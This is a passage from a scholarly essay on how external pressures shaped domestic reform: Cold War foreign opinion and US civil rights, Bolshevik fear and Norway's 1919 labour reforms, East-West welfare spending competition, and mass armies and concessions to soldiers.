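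On 11 June 1963 Kennedy announced that he would ask Congress for a civil rights law. This became the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a clear reform that banned discrimination in restaurants, hotels and employment. The timing fits the argument that foreign audiences encouraged reform, but protests were also spreading to many American cities, and Kennedy feared more violence. In his speech he mentioned the message Americans sent the world by accepting segregation, but said the message they sent one another mattered more. Congress then took a year to pass the law, and the Midwestern Republicans whose votes ended the Southern senators' filibuster had little reason to worry about African opinion. Foreign opinion probably had more influence on Kennedy's decision to propose the law than on its passage.

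### Did reform depend on white interests?

For a century before *Brown*, Black Americans had challenged segregated schools in court, usually without success. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, the legal scholar Derrick Bell (1980) attributed their victory in 1954 to *interest convergence*, his theory that whites accommodate Black people's interest in racial equality only when doing so also serves white interests. He argued that ending legal segregation served white interests in three ways. It would help the United States compete with communist countries for support in the developing world, reassure Black veterans that the ideals they had fought for also applied at home, and make it easier to industrialise the South. Dudziak's research later supplied much of the archival evidence for his claim about the Cold War.

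Bell's theory explains the timing of *Brown* better than the idea that judges simply came to see segregation as wrong. It also predicts the disappointing results that followed, since white support should fade once white interests are satisfied. Its weakness is the claim that Black Americans gain rights only when reform also serves white interests. Almost any reform benefits some powerful white people, so a historian who looks for a benefit afterwards will usually find one. To test the theory, we would need to know in advance which interests count and how strong they must be.

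White interests also conflicted. Briker and Driver show in *Brown and Red* that many segregationists believed the Cold War made it necessary to preserve segregation. They saw integration as the work of an overbearing central government, thought it would divide the country as Moscow wanted, and accused civil rights activists of communist ties. Herman Talmadge, a former governor of Georgia, asked in a 1955 book why anyone should care what *Pravda* printed about the United States. According to Tang, the book sold 10,000 copies in a week. Because white Americans disagreed about what the Cold War required, a historian still has to explain why the State Department's view prevailed in Washington.

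*Trying to Save the White Man's Soul* (2024), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, challenges the assumption that racial subjugation harms only its victims. If white people always stood to gain from ending it, a sudden convergence of interests could not explain why reform came in 1954. Instead, white leaders would have begun to notice an interest they already had, and foreign newspapers may have helped them see it.

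### Roosevelt and Truman

The sociologist Doug McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, argues that the Cold War led Truman to act on civil rights where Franklin Roosevelt had not. Roosevelt held liberal views and won the 1936 election by an enormous margin, with most Black voters supporting a Democrat for the first time, but he would not even endorse bills against lynching. Truman had never won a presidential election before 1948, and he used racist language in private. Yet he set up a committee on civil rights in 1946, and in July 1948 he ordered the armed forces to desegregate and created a board to hear complaints of discrimination in federal employment. Angry Southern Democrats broke away and ran Strom Thurmond against him. McAdam, who had explained civil rights reform mainly through domestic politics in an earlier book, attributes the difference between the presidents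 to pleas from diplomats in western Europe and the developing world for reforms to counter Soviet propaganda, citing Layton's research.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Roosevelt did act once, in 1941, when he created a commission against discrimination in government work and defence industries after the Black union leader A. Philip Randolph had called for a march on Washington. Roosevelt also had much more to lose in Congress, where he needed Southern Democrats to pass his economic programme.

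Truman's advisers, by contrast, expected Congress to reject the major parts of his programme whatever he did. A campaign memo quoted by Dudziak urged him to go as far as he could in recommending protection for minorities, because the Black vote would otherwise go to the Republicans. The advisers also assumed that the South could be "safely ignored", but Thurmond won four Southern states. Truman therefore took the risk that puzzles McAdam partly because his advisers miscalculated.

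The Black vote had grown because Southern farm workers, many of whom had been unable to vote, had moved north in great numbers. Most settled in seven industrial states that could decide a presidential election. By McAdam's own account, the Republican Thomas Dewey would have won in both 1944 and 1948 if the Black vote had split the other way between the parties. Votes seem to explain Truman's order to desegregate the armed forces, which he signed during a close campaign, better than foreign opinion does. Randolph was also threatening to urge Black men to refuse to serve in a segregated army, which made soldiers an audience too.

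Truman probably created the committee on civil rights mainly because of what he heard at a meeting in September 1946. Walter White of the NAACP told him about the violence against Black veterans, including Isaac Woodard, whom a police chief in South Carolina had beaten until he was blind. Truman promised the committee after that meeting, before the campaign memo and before his speech of March 1947 committing the United States to resisting communism abroad. In its 1947 report, the committee gave moral, economic and international reasons for action, and warned that "the world's press and radios" were full of the American record on civil rights.

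Foreign opinion therefore looks strongest as an explanation for the *Brown* brief, which was filed when no election was coming, and weaker for Truman's earlier decisions. Some government actions served both foreign policy and electoral purposes. For example, Tang reports that Truman mentioned the Justice Department's earlier civil rights briefs to Black audiences during his 1948 campaign.

### The Second World War

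Reformers had appealed to foreign opinion long before the Cold War. In 1893 the journalist Ida B. Wells went to England to win support for her campaign against lynching. During the Second World War the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Japan was telling people across Asia that they could expect no justice from white Americans. In 1944 the Swedish social scientist Gunnar Myrdal wrote that the United States needed to integrate Black Americans for the sake of its "international prestige, power, and future security".

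The Second World War did much to prepare for reform, in ways that would have mattered even without a Soviet rival. The NAACP gained a mass membership for the first time, and fighting a racist enemy made segregation harder to defend. Attacks on returning veterans, such as Isaac Woodard and George Dorsey, caused outrage at home as well as abroad.

But a rival's propaganda did not by itself bring much reform between 1941 and 1945, and the armed forces stayed segregated. This may be because people in places like Malaya, who heard Japan's broadcasts, had no government of their own that could choose a side. India and Ceylon had such governments after the war, and Ghana did later. The comparison only loosely supports the condition that an audience must be able to choose a side, because the U.S. government also had less time for reform during the war.

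### How the movement used foreign opinion

The NAACP, not foreign criticism, began the campaign against segregated schools. It planned the campaign in the mid-1930s, when its leaders thought that Roosevelt's appointments to the Supreme Court had improved their chances. The Justice Department could file its brief against segregation only because the plaintiffs had sued.

The civil rights movement also deliberately used the Cold War to press for reform. After *Brown*, White wrote to American ambassadors in at least thirteen countries, asking whether the ruling had increased faith in the United States. According to Dudziak, favourable answers gave the NAACP an argument for further reform and helped it defend itself against people who called it subversive. In 1958 an NAACP spokesman predicted that communists would "go to town" with the Wilson case, and CORE warned Dulles of the same danger.

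Levine, in *Was the Civil Rights Movement successful because of the Cold War?*, argues that the movement's own choices also mattered. In Albany, Georgia, the authorities behaved politely and conceded nothing, and the campaign failed. The movement's leaders then chose Birmingham because they expected Connor to respond with brutality that would look terrible on television. In a later essay quoted by Levine, McAdam himself concluded that the victories owed "at least as much" to the movement's creativity and courage as to favourable circumstances.

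Foreign opinion and protest also strengthened each other. In McAdam's account, worries about the Cold War led federal officials to act in the late 1940s, which suggested to activists that the government might give way. Civil rights organisations gained members, lawsuits increased, and later protests gave foreign newspapers more to report. Foreigners therefore exerted pressure largely through Americans who could organise, sue and attract news coverage. Soviet citizens had no such organisations, which may be one reason a Soviet equivalent is hard to find.

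### Limits on the reform

The Cold War also damaged the civil rights movement. Officials revoked the passports of critics such as the singer Paul Robeson, and anti-communist investigations made other activists afraid to speak. Groups that survived had to present their aims as improving American democracy, and Dudziak argues that this largely kept off the agenda the links between race and class and criticism of European colonialism. Foreign audiences could see a "whites only" sign much more easily than bad housing or low wages, so their pressure mostly concerned legal segregation.

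Foreign interest in American civil rights fell in the mid-1960s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 convinced many observers abroad that the federal government supported change. By 1966 the war in Vietnam had replaced race as the main subject of foreign criticism of the United States. Dudziak cautiously suggests that this loss of attention may have helped weaken support at home for deeper reform. Riots in American cities and a backlash among white voters could also explain the weaker support.

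School desegregation does not fit the suggestion neatly. In 1964 about one Black pupil in fifty in the South attended a school with a white majority. By 1970 it was about one in three, and most of that change came after foreign newspapers had turned to Vietnam. Federal officials brought it about by using the Civil Rights Act to threaten segregated districts with the loss of federal money, and the courts stopped accepting delay. Foreign pressure may have helped to create these powers, but officials no longer needed it to use them. This is evidence that a reform can outlast the attention of the foreign audience that helped to bring it about, at least where the reform has become law and domestic groups can insist on enforcement.

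### What the archives can and cannot show

The State Department's files contain thousands of records on foreign reactions to American racism, which show what diplomats reported and when. The Justice Department's briefs show which arguments its lawyers thought would work. Together, these sources establish that officials at the highest levels believed segregation was hurting the country abroad and said so before some of the most important decisions.

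The records are less reliable on how much this belief mattered. Diplomats were paid to report foreign opinion, so their files would contain much of it even if the White House cared mainly about votes in states like Illinois. In the early 1950s, an appeal to national security was also a safe way to argue for a controversial reform, so people who wanted the reform for moral reasons had good reason to make one. Some records may instead understate the belief's influence. Dudziak notes that Supreme Court case files, where legal historians usually look, contain little sign of the justices' worries about foreign opinion, so a historian who relied on them would miss the subject.

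Archival records cannot show what would have happened without the Cold War rivalry. Some reform would probably have come anyway, because Black migration north, the growth of the NAACP and civil rights lawsuits were all under way before the Cold War. It might have come later and with less help from the executive branch. Other countries offer only a rough comparison, because none combined legal segregation with free elections and a claim to lead the democratic world. The argument that foreign opinion contributed to reform therefore rests on timing and on decisions, such as the *Brown* brief, that had unusually weak domestic motives.

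## Workers, communism and the growth of the welfare state

Unlike most foreign critics of American segregation, workers in capitalist countries could vote and strike in the country they wanted to change, and after 1917 they could also support a movement that wanted to end capitalism. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, a communist since the 1930s, thought this had made their lives much better. In a 1990 article quoted by Obinger and Schmitt, he wrote that everything that made Western democracy worthwhile for ordinary people, from social security to high wages, was "the result of fear". He thought that Stalin, whatever he did to the Russians, had benefited workers in the West.

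Hobsbawm named fears of capitalism's own instability, of organised workers at home and of communism as a real alternative. After the Depression of the 1930s, the first would have given governments a reason to prevent unemployment even without a communist rival. He ran the other two together, but they imply different behaviour. A government that feared revolt should have conceded most when workers were organised, angry and able to take power, and stopped when the danger passed. A government worried about how life in the Soviet bloc looked to its own voters might have raised pensions even where nobody expected a revolution.

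Both fears can fit the audience argument. A French worker could exit without moving to Moscow, because voting communist already meant backing the rival's system. But fear of revolt does not require a foreign rival, so evidence of that fear alone gives the argument little support.

### Norway from 1915 to 1924

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 and in March 1919 founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to help revolutionaries in other countries. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) argues that these events frightened elites elsewhere into concessions they had long refused. Its main case is Norway, which Rasmussen and Knutsen say they chose largely because they could read the archives. Norway is also a useful case because it was neutral in the First World War, so its reforms were not a reward for fighting.

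In 1915 the Norwegian parliament rejected an eight-hour working day by 70 votes to 20. The employers' federation opposed any legal limit on hours and said shorter hours would be ruinous. In 1918 a third of the members voted for the eight-hour day, and in the summer of 1919 both chambers passed it by acclamation. An election had brought in new members, but thirty-one who had opposed the 1918 proposal were still there and accepted the law.

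Between those votes, revolutions had broken out in Finland and Germany, and radicals had taken over the Norwegian Labour Party, which joined the Comintern in 1919. In January 1919 Lars Rasmussen, the head of the employers' federation, warned its board that workers might seize power if employers pushed back too hard, and said the federation would have to "renege on some of our old principles". The minutes were secret and the federation intended to destroy them, so they are better evidence of motive than most political speeches. But Rasmussen was trying to win over reluctant employers, so he may have exaggerated the danger.

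Politicians also seem to have been frightened. In a short summary of the book, *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen quote the Conservative prime minister, Halvorsen, as saying in 1920 that people expected "the hardest of civil wars". He also set out who should govern if a coup removed the cabinet.

The concession was expensive because the law did not let employers cut daily pay, and two-thirds of union members had been working 54 hours a week or more. For them, a 48-hour week at the same pay raised hourly pay by at least 12.5 percent. Employers probably did not give way only because they feared revolution. One of their objections had been that foreign competitors would work longer hours, and this became much weaker in 1919, when the countries that signed the Treaty of Versailles committed themselves to the eight-hour day.

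Parliament also changed the electoral system in 1919. Labour had won 18 seats at the previous election, when a proportional share would have been 41. Fredrik Stang, a leading Conservative, wrote in the newspaper *Aftenposten* that the choice was between electoral reform and revolution. Gunnar Knudsen, the Liberal prime minister, had resisted reform for years and first showed signs of accepting it in August 1918, four months after the radicals took over the Labour Party.

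The workers did not get everything that elites seemed ready to give. In 1919 the government appointed a commission on public ownership of industry. The Conservatives voted to continue it every year until 1922, but in 1923 they withdrew its funding and limited it to a theoretical study. Parliament chose a tax-funded old-age pension in 1923 but never voted to put it into effect, and a Labour government passed a smaller version in 1936. Workers also lost much of what they had gained in wage bargaining. A government arbitrator had raised paid holiday from six days to fourteen, but after a failed strike in 1922 it fell to eight, and wages were cut heavily.

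By 1923 the danger of revolution had faded and Labour had left the Comintern. The eight-hour day and the new electoral system survived, but most of the unfinished plans were dropped or shelved. This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, since a promise made under threat is unlikely to be kept once the threat has gone. How much Norwegian workers gained depended on how much parliament had put into law while it still feared revolution.

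The case supports the first half of Hobsbawm's claim better than the second. In 1919 Soviet Russia was fighting a civil war and could not point to a higher standard of living. Norwegian elites feared their own workers, and Russia mattered as an example for them and a possible source of money and organisation. Social systems were competing, but this was hardly yet a competition between great powers.

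### Measuring fear in other countries

To find out whether Norway was unusual, Rasmussen and Knutsen needed to measure how threatened elites felt in each country. They used the invitations that Leon Trotsky, a Bolshevik leader, sent out in January 1919 for the Comintern's first meeting. These went only to radical parties and unions, not to moderate social democrats. Rasmussen and Knutsen treat an invitation both as an expert opinion on where revolution was likely and as a warning that elites could see. *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* lists 28 countries with invited groups, mostly European but including the United States, Australia and Japan. Delegates from fifteen of them attended with voting rights. Using attendance instead of invitations gives similar results.

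The main outcome is the legal working week for men in industry, before overtime begins. In 1919 it was about 11 hours shorter in the invited countries than elsewhere. Comparing each country with its own past, which removes lasting differences between countries, gives almost the same gap. The timing also fits, as the average difference grew from three hours in 1916 to six in 1917 and twelve in 1919. When Rasmussen and Knutsen pretended that the invitations had gone out in earlier years, they found no clear effect.

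The 11-hour figure depends on how the dataset treats countries without a law, though. Where no national law limited hours, it records 72 a week, or twelve hours a day for six days. When a country passed its first 48-hour law, its recorded hours therefore fell by 24, even if most of its factories already worked 54. Britain and the United States are recorded at 72 hours in 1919 because they had no such law, although unions there had negotiated shorter weeks. Another estimate, which is easier to interpret, is that invited countries were 41 percentage points more likely to pass a law in 1919 that shortened hours. Since 41 percent of 24 hours is about 10, the two results are probably much the same finding.

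Social insurance shows a similar pattern. By 1925, industrial workers in invited countries were covered by roughly one and a half to two and a half more programmes than workers elsewhere, and no country had more than five. Their sickness benefits lasted 16 to 30 weeks longer, and their unemployment benefits six to eight weeks longer.

The gap in hours never falls below nine when Rasmussen and Knutsen control separately for union membership, social democratic parties, wartime mobilisation and membership of the new International Labour Organization. These controls address the possibility that Trotsky invited groups from countries where labour was already strong and reform was coming anyway. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland all stayed neutral in the war and adopted a working week of 48 hours or less in 1919.

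They also tried predicting the invitations from the manifesto that radical socialists signed at Zimmerwald, Switzerland, in 1915, before the Bolshevik Revolution. This raises the estimate to between 15 and 21 hours. This larger estimate is not very reassuring, because a labour movement that was radical in 1915 could have won shorter hours later in ways unrelated to the Comintern.

The result is weaker outside Europe, where it is not statistically clear in one of the stricter tests. Some invited countries reformed little or not at all. Hungary passed few reforms, and elites in Japan and the United States relied mainly on repression. Rasmussen and Knutsen suspected that autocratic governments would be more likely to repress, but their first tests did not clearly support this. It is therefore still unclear why some frightened elites choose reform and others choose a substitute for it, and the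 audience argument depends heavily on the answer.

### How long the gains lasted

The gap in legal hours narrowed, but the raw difference was still three to five hours by 1989. The gap averages 10.7 hours with data up to 1925, 8.4 with data up to 1939, and 7.5 with data up to 1988.

Rasmussen and Knutsen think communist parties kept up the pressure after the original scare had passed. Countries whose delegates attended the 1919 meeting were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to have a communist party later. From the 1940s, invited countries with a communist party had a legal working week one or two hours shorter than invited countries without one. When the estimates control for communist parties, the 1919 invitations no longer clearly predict working hours in the series that run to 1960 and 1988.

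This is plausible, but part of the gap in later decades of the long series may come from countries under communist rule. Rasmussen and Knutsen always leave out Russia, but apparently not Bulgaria or Romania, which were also on the 1919 list. Communists governed both after the Second World War and wrote their labour laws, so capitalists' fear had nothing to do with the shorter hours there. The effect in the 1920s does not have this problem.

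### Western Europe after 1945

After 1945 the Soviet Union was a great power with troops in the middle of Europe, and communists sat in the French and Italian governments until 1947. Hobsbawm mostly had this setting in mind. Western European countries differed enough to show which of the two fears was at work.

Revolt was unlikely in West Germany. The Communist Party won 5.7 percent of the vote in 1949, and the constitutional court banned it in 1956. But neighbouring East Germany claimed to have abolished unemployment and exploitation. In 1953 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, announced a broad welfare reform and argued that West Germany must remain attractive to people in the East. The Social Democrat Ludwig Preller, quoted by Obinger and Schmitt, said in the same year that in the Cold War generous welfare would muster "the biggest battalions". The pension law of 1957 raised pensions steeply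 and tied them to wages. It also helped Adenauer's party win an absolute majority a few months later, so ordinary electoral motives could explain much of the law. Still, the West German case shows that politicians could take the rival system into account without fearing an uprising.

Italy's governments faced a large communist party and had reason to fear both revolt and unfavourable comparison with communism. From 1950 the Christian Democrats broke up large estates, especially in the south, where communists and socialists were organising landless peasants. They hoped to create small landowners loyal to the governing parties. They also spent money on housing and public works, and used welfare benefits to win votes. Land reform was a full reform because it permanently changed who owned the land. Benefits that depended on supporting a particular party were closer to payment, one of the substitutes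 for reform. The communists opposed the social security plans of the late 1940s, saying they would weaken the class struggle, which suggests they too expected welfare to win workers over.

In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, Social Democrats competed with communists for the same voters. They presented their welfare states as a middle way between American capitalism and Soviet socialism, and ministers promoted the model abroad. Danish communists claimed that rearmament for NATO would be paid for out of welfare, and the Conservative defence minister spent a whole radio address in 1952 denying it. American officials pressed for harsher measures against communists, but Scandinavian Social Democrats and trade unionists thought social reform was a better defence.

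In Finland, Communists won about a fifth of the vote and joined the government in 1966, during the years when the country's welfare state is usually thought to have taken off. They influenced reform from within the government, so others had less need to reform out of fear of them.

Britain fits Hobsbawm's claim least well. William Beveridge published the plan for its welfare state in 1942, when the Soviet Union was an ally, and a Labour government opened the National Health Service in 1948. The Communist Party had won two seats in parliament in 1945. Labour's large majority, the war and memories of the Depression explain Britain's reforms with little need to invoke the Soviet Union.

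The country histories therefore support a limited version of the claim. Politicians in several countries had communism in mind when they designed welfare programmes, and the rivalry made it easier for moderate socialists and Christian Democrats to work together. But Western economies were also growing fast enough to pay for new benefits, and we cannot tell from the histories how much smaller the welfare state would have been without a rival.

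### Testing for a welfare race

To measure the effect, Obinger and Schmitt tracked social spending from 1961 to 1989 in 16 West European countries and five from the Eastern bloc (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union). They used the International Labour Organization's measure, which counts pensions, medical care, unemployment pay and similar benefits as a share of national output. East Germany is missing because it had no figures for the 1960s.

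The method uses a *spatial lag*, which is an average of what other countries did, used to help predict what one country does. Here, the other countries are those in the rival bloc. For Austria in 1975 the lag is the average change in social spending in the five Eastern countries, and for Poland it is the average change in the 16 Western ones. Simplified, the estimate is

change in a country's spending = ρ × (rival bloc's average change the year before) + other factors

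The other factors include economic growth, income, the share of old people and how much the country already spent. If ρ is zero, what the rival bloc did makes no difference. If ρ is 0.28, for every extra percentage point the rival bloc added to its spending, a country added an extra 0.28 of a point to its own a year later.

For all 21 countries over the whole period, ρ is 0.28 with a standard error of 0.10. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, but this one is almost three times its standard error, so it is reasonably secure. Using changes from the same year instead of the year before lowers ρ to 0.16. ρ is 0.19 when Obinger and Schmitt add five democracies outside Europe, including the United States, and 0.23 when they allow for countries copying others in their own bloc.

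Splitting the period into decades, and looking at Western countries alone, changes the picture. The standard errors are in brackets.

| Period | All 21 countries | 16 Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | −0.15 (0.25) | −0.31 (0.27) |
| 1970s | 0.48 (0.15) | 0.76 (0.25) |
| 1980s | 0.22 (0.13) | 0.10 (0.14) |
| Whole period | 0.28 (0.10) | 0.06 (0.06) |

For the West as a whole, the estimated effect over the full period is close to zero, and it is clear only in the 1970s. The estimate for the 1960s has the opposite sign from the one expected, but it is too imprecise to mean anything. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the rivalry was mainly military in the 1960s and that détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s, moved it into other areas. This is possible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. If Hobsbawm is right, we would more naturally expect the strongest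 effect when communism frightened people most.

In 18 rich democracies, social spending rose from 10.6 percent of GDP in 1960 to 21.5 percent in 1990, or about 0.36 of a point a year. If Eastern spending had risen at that pace and ρ were 0.28, the rivalry would have added roughly 0.10 of a point a year in the West. But the estimates also imply that each extra point of existing spending reduces the next year's increase by about 0.11 of a point, so the total addition would level off at roughly 0.9 of a point (0.10 ÷ 0.11), out of an actual rise of almost 11. Using the Western estimate for the 1970s instead, competition would have added about 1.7 points over that decade. Obinger and Schmitt call regime competition "one of the main driving forces" of the welfare state's growth, which seems too strong for effects of this size.

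The calculation could also understate the effect of the rivalry. The estimates give every country its own constant, so they cannot pick up the effect of a threat that stayed the same throughout the period. They detect only whether countries sped up or slowed down in response to changes in the other bloc. A government that built a generous pension system in 1957 because it feared communism, and then kept it going, would look unaffected.

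### A shared shock or a race

The main result may also reflect causes other than competition. When all countries in the rival bloc count equally, every Western country has the same Eastern average in a given year, so the 588 observations contain only about 28 different Eastern averages and 28 Western ones. Anything else that pushed up spending across the West soon after it rose in the East would look like competition. The result held when Obinger and Schmitt accounted for general trends and the oil crises of the 1970s, but these checks cannot rule out every shared cause.

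Workers' unrest is a plausible common cause of the growth in welfare spending in both blocs. France had a general strike in 1968, Italy had a wave of strikes in 1969, and protests in Poland brought down the party leader in December 1970. Governments on both sides then spent more. If each was responding to fear of revolt by its own workers, spending would have risen together in the two blocs, and the rival's welfare policy would not have mattered much.

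Weighting rival countries by nearness offers a better test of competition, because it gives Austria a different Eastern average from Portugal. The results did not support Obinger and Schmitt's expectation that countries near the other bloc would react more. With these weights, ρ is 0.26 with a one-year delay, slightly below the 0.28 for equal weights. In the same year it is 0.11, which is not clearly different from zero. Giving larger economies more weight, on the theory that the Soviet Union was the main point of comparison, did not strengthen the effect either.

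The most important prediction of the audience argument to test is that governments reacted most strongly to Eastern spending where many workers voted communist, because those governments had the most to lose to the rival's supporters. Obinger and Schmitt found no such difference. The estimated extra reaction for each additional percentage point of the communist vote is −0.001, with a standard error of 0.012.

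### Were workers the contested audience?

Western workers met most of the conditions for a contested audience. Employers and armies needed them, they could exit by voting communist, and they could easily notice low wages or poor pensions. The Norwegian evidence suggests that elites made costly concessions to workers in 1919 partly because of events in Russia. For the period after 1961, the result on communist parties counts against the idea that competition worked by winning back communist voters.

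The idea could still be right in at least two ways. Communist strength may have influenced how generous welfare systems were when governments built them in the 1940s and 1950s, which the comparison of yearly changes would miss. It may also have led governments to spend on things that the data leave out, such as Italian land reform and public housing. Both seem historically plausible to me, but Obinger and Schmitt's estimates don't support either.

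Alternatively, the audience may have been the whole electorate. In West Germany, for instance, the comparison with the East mattered to millions who would never have voted communist. These voters were a weaker kind of contested audience, because few were likely to change sides. Governments' wish to impress them is also hard to separate from ordinary competition for votes.

Communist governments may have reacted more strongly to Western spending than Western governments did to theirs. That would help explain why the estimate for all 21 countries is much larger than the one for the West alone, but the two estimates use different controls, so this is only a hint. A stronger reaction in the East is also politically plausible, since communist leaders could not claim legitimacy from free elections, and the Soviet government promised better housing and more consumer goods partly to show that socialism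 could match the West. As in East Germany after the Wall, fear of unrest is a more likely motive than fear that workers would leave.

The biggest gap in this evidence is from 1945 to 1960, when communist parties in France and Italy were near their strongest and governments created many of the main Western welfare programmes. Obinger and Schmitt start in 1961 because most communist countries have no comparable figures for the 1950s. The figures therefore don't cover the years in which the claim is most likely to be true, and the country histories are the best evidence for them. Some of the figures from 1961 onwards are also estimates. Data are missing for Spain from 1967 to 1974 and for Poland from 1981 to 1983, and Obinger and Schmitt filled these gaps by linear interpolation.

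### After 1989

The Soviet bloc collapsed between 1989 and 1991, while Western employers still needed workers and Western politicians still needed their votes. If fear of communism had been sustaining the welfare state, cutting it should then have become easier. Obinger and Schmitt mention this implication but do not test it, because their data end in 1989.

The welfare state began to decline too early for a simple version of Hobsbawm's claim. Average social spending in Western Europe peaked in the early 1980s and fell as a share of output until 1989, while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. Hobsbawm singled out full employment as the post-war policy aimed most directly at workers, and *Welfare-State Regress in Western Europe*, by the sociologist Walter Korpi, counts it as part of the post-war European welfare state. Yet mass unemployment returned in much of the region in the 1970s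 and 1980s. A defender of Hobsbawm could reply that by then few Western workers envied Soviet ones, so communism had stopped being a credible alternative before it collapsed. That may well be right, but it makes the end of the rivalry hard to date, and therefore the theory hard to test.

After 1989, Western European governments cut some social protections and added others. Sweden cut sickness and unemployment benefits in the early 1990s, during a banking crisis, and Germany cut support for the long-term unemployed in 2005. But Germany also introduced compulsory insurance for long-term care in 1995, Britain its first national minimum wage in 1999, and France a 35-hour week from 2000. *Continental European welfare states*, a survey chapter, also describes cuts to public pensions and support for the long-term unemployed, alongside more help for working parents and more benefits that do not depend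 on past contributions.

Most West European countries spent a larger share of GDP on social protection in 2019 than in 1990. The increase overstates how much more generous they became, since an ageing population raises spending on pensions and health care even if individual benefits do not improve. A country can also spend more overall while paying each unemployed person less. For similar reasons, *The end of welfare states as we know them?* (Sowula, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) warns against judging welfare states by a single measure.

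Still, welfare states came nowhere near collapse after the Soviet Union fell. One explanation is that laws and institutions outlast the pressure that produced them, as the Norwegian eight-hour day did. Pensioners and hospital staff vote, and governments that threaten them tend to lose elections. But inertia cannot explain why Germany created a new branch of social insurance after the Soviet Union had gone. The simplest explanation is that the workers and voters who wanted it still mattered to German politicians, even without a communist rival.

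## Mass armies and concessions to those who fought

Germany still needed its workers after 1989, so we can learn little from it about a state that stops needing people. Soldiers are a better case, because the great powers needed millions of them for about a century and far fewer from the late twentieth century. Many historians and economists have argued that, in return for mass military service, states extended the vote, provided schooling and pensions, and raised taxes on the rich. If so, such concessions should have become less secure, or at least rarer, once the armies shrank.

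### Why soldiers could ask for something

A government at war asks men to risk their lives for a victory from which other people may gain more. It can conscript them, but it is harder to make them fight well, and a demoralized army may desert or mutiny, as much of the Russian army did in 1917. Soldiers and their families can therefore ask for something in return. They rely mostly on voice rather than exit, because few soldiers can go over to the enemy.

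Concessions to those who fought usually come after the danger has passed, when the government may no longer want to make them. In April 1917 Wilhelm II promised to reform Prussia's voting system, which sorted men into three classes by the tax they paid and gave the richest far more weight. The Prussian lower house, elected under that system, voted down equal suffrage in 1918, and Prussians got it only through the revolution that November. In the Soviet Union, where voters could not remove the government, Stalin cancelled the payments that came with war medals, effective from 1948.

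People who already have the vote can use it to defend other concessions they win. In 1924 Congress promised American veterans of the First World War a bonus, most of it payable in 1945. When thousands of veterans came to Washington in 1932 to ask for the money early, the army drove them out. But veterans were also voters, and in 1936 Congress overrode President Roosevelt's veto and paid them early.

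Britain was unusually open about linking the vote to military service. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, about 40 percent of whom had not had it before. Men who had served could vote from 19, and many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years.

Other cases are poor examples of governments granting rights in return for military service. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it still had a small volunteer army. Prussia introduced conscription well before it had a parliament, and then kept its three-class voting system for almost seventy years. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most Black Southerners still could not vote in 1945. Military service gave people a strong claim to political rights, but a government could refuse it if it had other ways of keeping an army together.

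Army doctors kept rejecting recruits as unfit, which gave states a reason to improve soldiers' lives even without a bargain. ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* reports that worries about unfit recruits helped inspire early labour protection in nineteenth-century Austria. In Japan the military lobbied for a Ministry of Health and Welfare, which opened in 1938, and national health insurance soon followed. A government with this motive would look after recruits who had asked for nothing, but would lose the motive once it needed fewer of them.

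### How armies grew and shrank

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below cover only years when a power was at war.

| Century | Average army | Largest army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
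| 19th | 482,000 | 2 million | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 12.5 million | 3.4% |

Armies grew roughly in line with population for three centuries. In the twentieth century the share of people in uniform doubled, mainly because of the two world wars, in which France mobilised more than 15 percent of its population.

Before the railway, an army had to live off the land it crossed or haul its food in wagons, and Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly to avoid starving. Railways could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war. After that year, wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. They find no such jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with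 inventing the mass army.

Onorato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that governments built more railways because they wanted big armies, which would reverse the explanation. They cite research showing that governments expecting war tended to take control of railways without building more track. They also compare the British army with the navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917, the army grew by 1,231 percent and the navy by a little over 150 percent.

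Railways also changed who served. Until the late nineteenth century, men with money in most of Europe could buy a replacement or claim an exemption. Countries with more railway track were more likely to adopt universal conscription, which ended most of these options. A bargain with soldiers then involved the middle classes as well as peasants and the urban poor.

After 1970, wartime armies were about 1.2 million men smaller than before, and the share of the population serving fell by 2 percentage points, roughly cancelling the rise after 1859. Onorato and colleagues attribute the decline to weapons that can hit distant targets precisely, such as cruise missiles. They note that from the late 1970s Soviet planners feared these weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army across Europe.

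The evidence that precision weapons led to smaller armies is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when both world wars are left out. Having nuclear weapons predicts smaller armies about as well as having cruise missiles does. Countries with cruise missiles also did not clearly become less likely to conscript. Armies certainly shrank, but precision weapons, nuclear deterrence and the lack of another world war are all plausible causes.

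### Pay for a small army, schools for a large one

A larger army may also change what rulers offer. *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which a small elite collects taxes and either keeps the money or spends it on public goods such as schools and roads. In peacetime the elite keeps everything, because it would pay the whole cost of public goods and receive little of the benefit. In a war it could lose its income to the enemy, and its chance of winning depends on how hard its soldiers fight. Soldiers fight harder when they have more to lose from defeat.

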